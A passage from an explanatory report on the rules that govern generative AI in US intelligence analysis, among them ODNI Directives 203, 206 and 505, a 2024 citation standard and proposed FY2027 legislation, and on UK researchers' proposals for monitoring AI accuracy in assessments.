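SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reported that some analytic managers had banned or severely limited generative AI, partly because they doubted that it added much to the work of highly trained analysts. SCSP, which promotes wider use of AI, considers this hesitation a mistake. A ban prevents over-reliance, but the agency also loses all the machine's correct answers and doesn't learn which ones it could have used.

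### Rules in force and rules under discussion

The main US rules on analytic products are older than today's language models. Directive 203 on analytic standards and Directive 206 on sourcing both date from January 2015, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Both directives govern finished products, so an analyst who uses AI to draft a report still has to meet them.

The most specific rule on AI is a citation standard that ODNI signed on 2 December 2024. It sets out how agencies should cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI, according to Federal News Network. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* reports that it also covers AI-generated reports and generative AI systems. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes the standard under Directive 206.

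A citation shows that an analyst used a particular tool, but not whether anyone checked the answer or whether the tool and the analyst relied on the same report. The standard concerns public and commercial information, so it is unclear how far it applies to an agency's own model used on classified intercepts.

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* deals with AI more generally. It requires each agency to name a chief AI officer but leaves analytic bias to Directive 203. The current status of ICD 505 is uncertain because it refers to an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the online copy is on ODNI's archive site.

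Congress has considered further rules in its intelligence bills for fiscal year 2027, which would bind agencies only if they become law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill (2026) includes a section on analytic standards for all-source products. It also contains measures on transparency and accountability in agencies' use of AI, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly. The House committee's version would establish a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community, as Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July.

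In Britain, Hughes and colleagues recommend that the body that produces an assessment should remain responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of the AI methods behind it. They also call for continuous monitoring, since a test before deployment cannot show how a system performs on later questions. These are researchers' proposals, not official rules. To follow them, an assessment body would need to keep the machine's original figures and record how its claims turned out.
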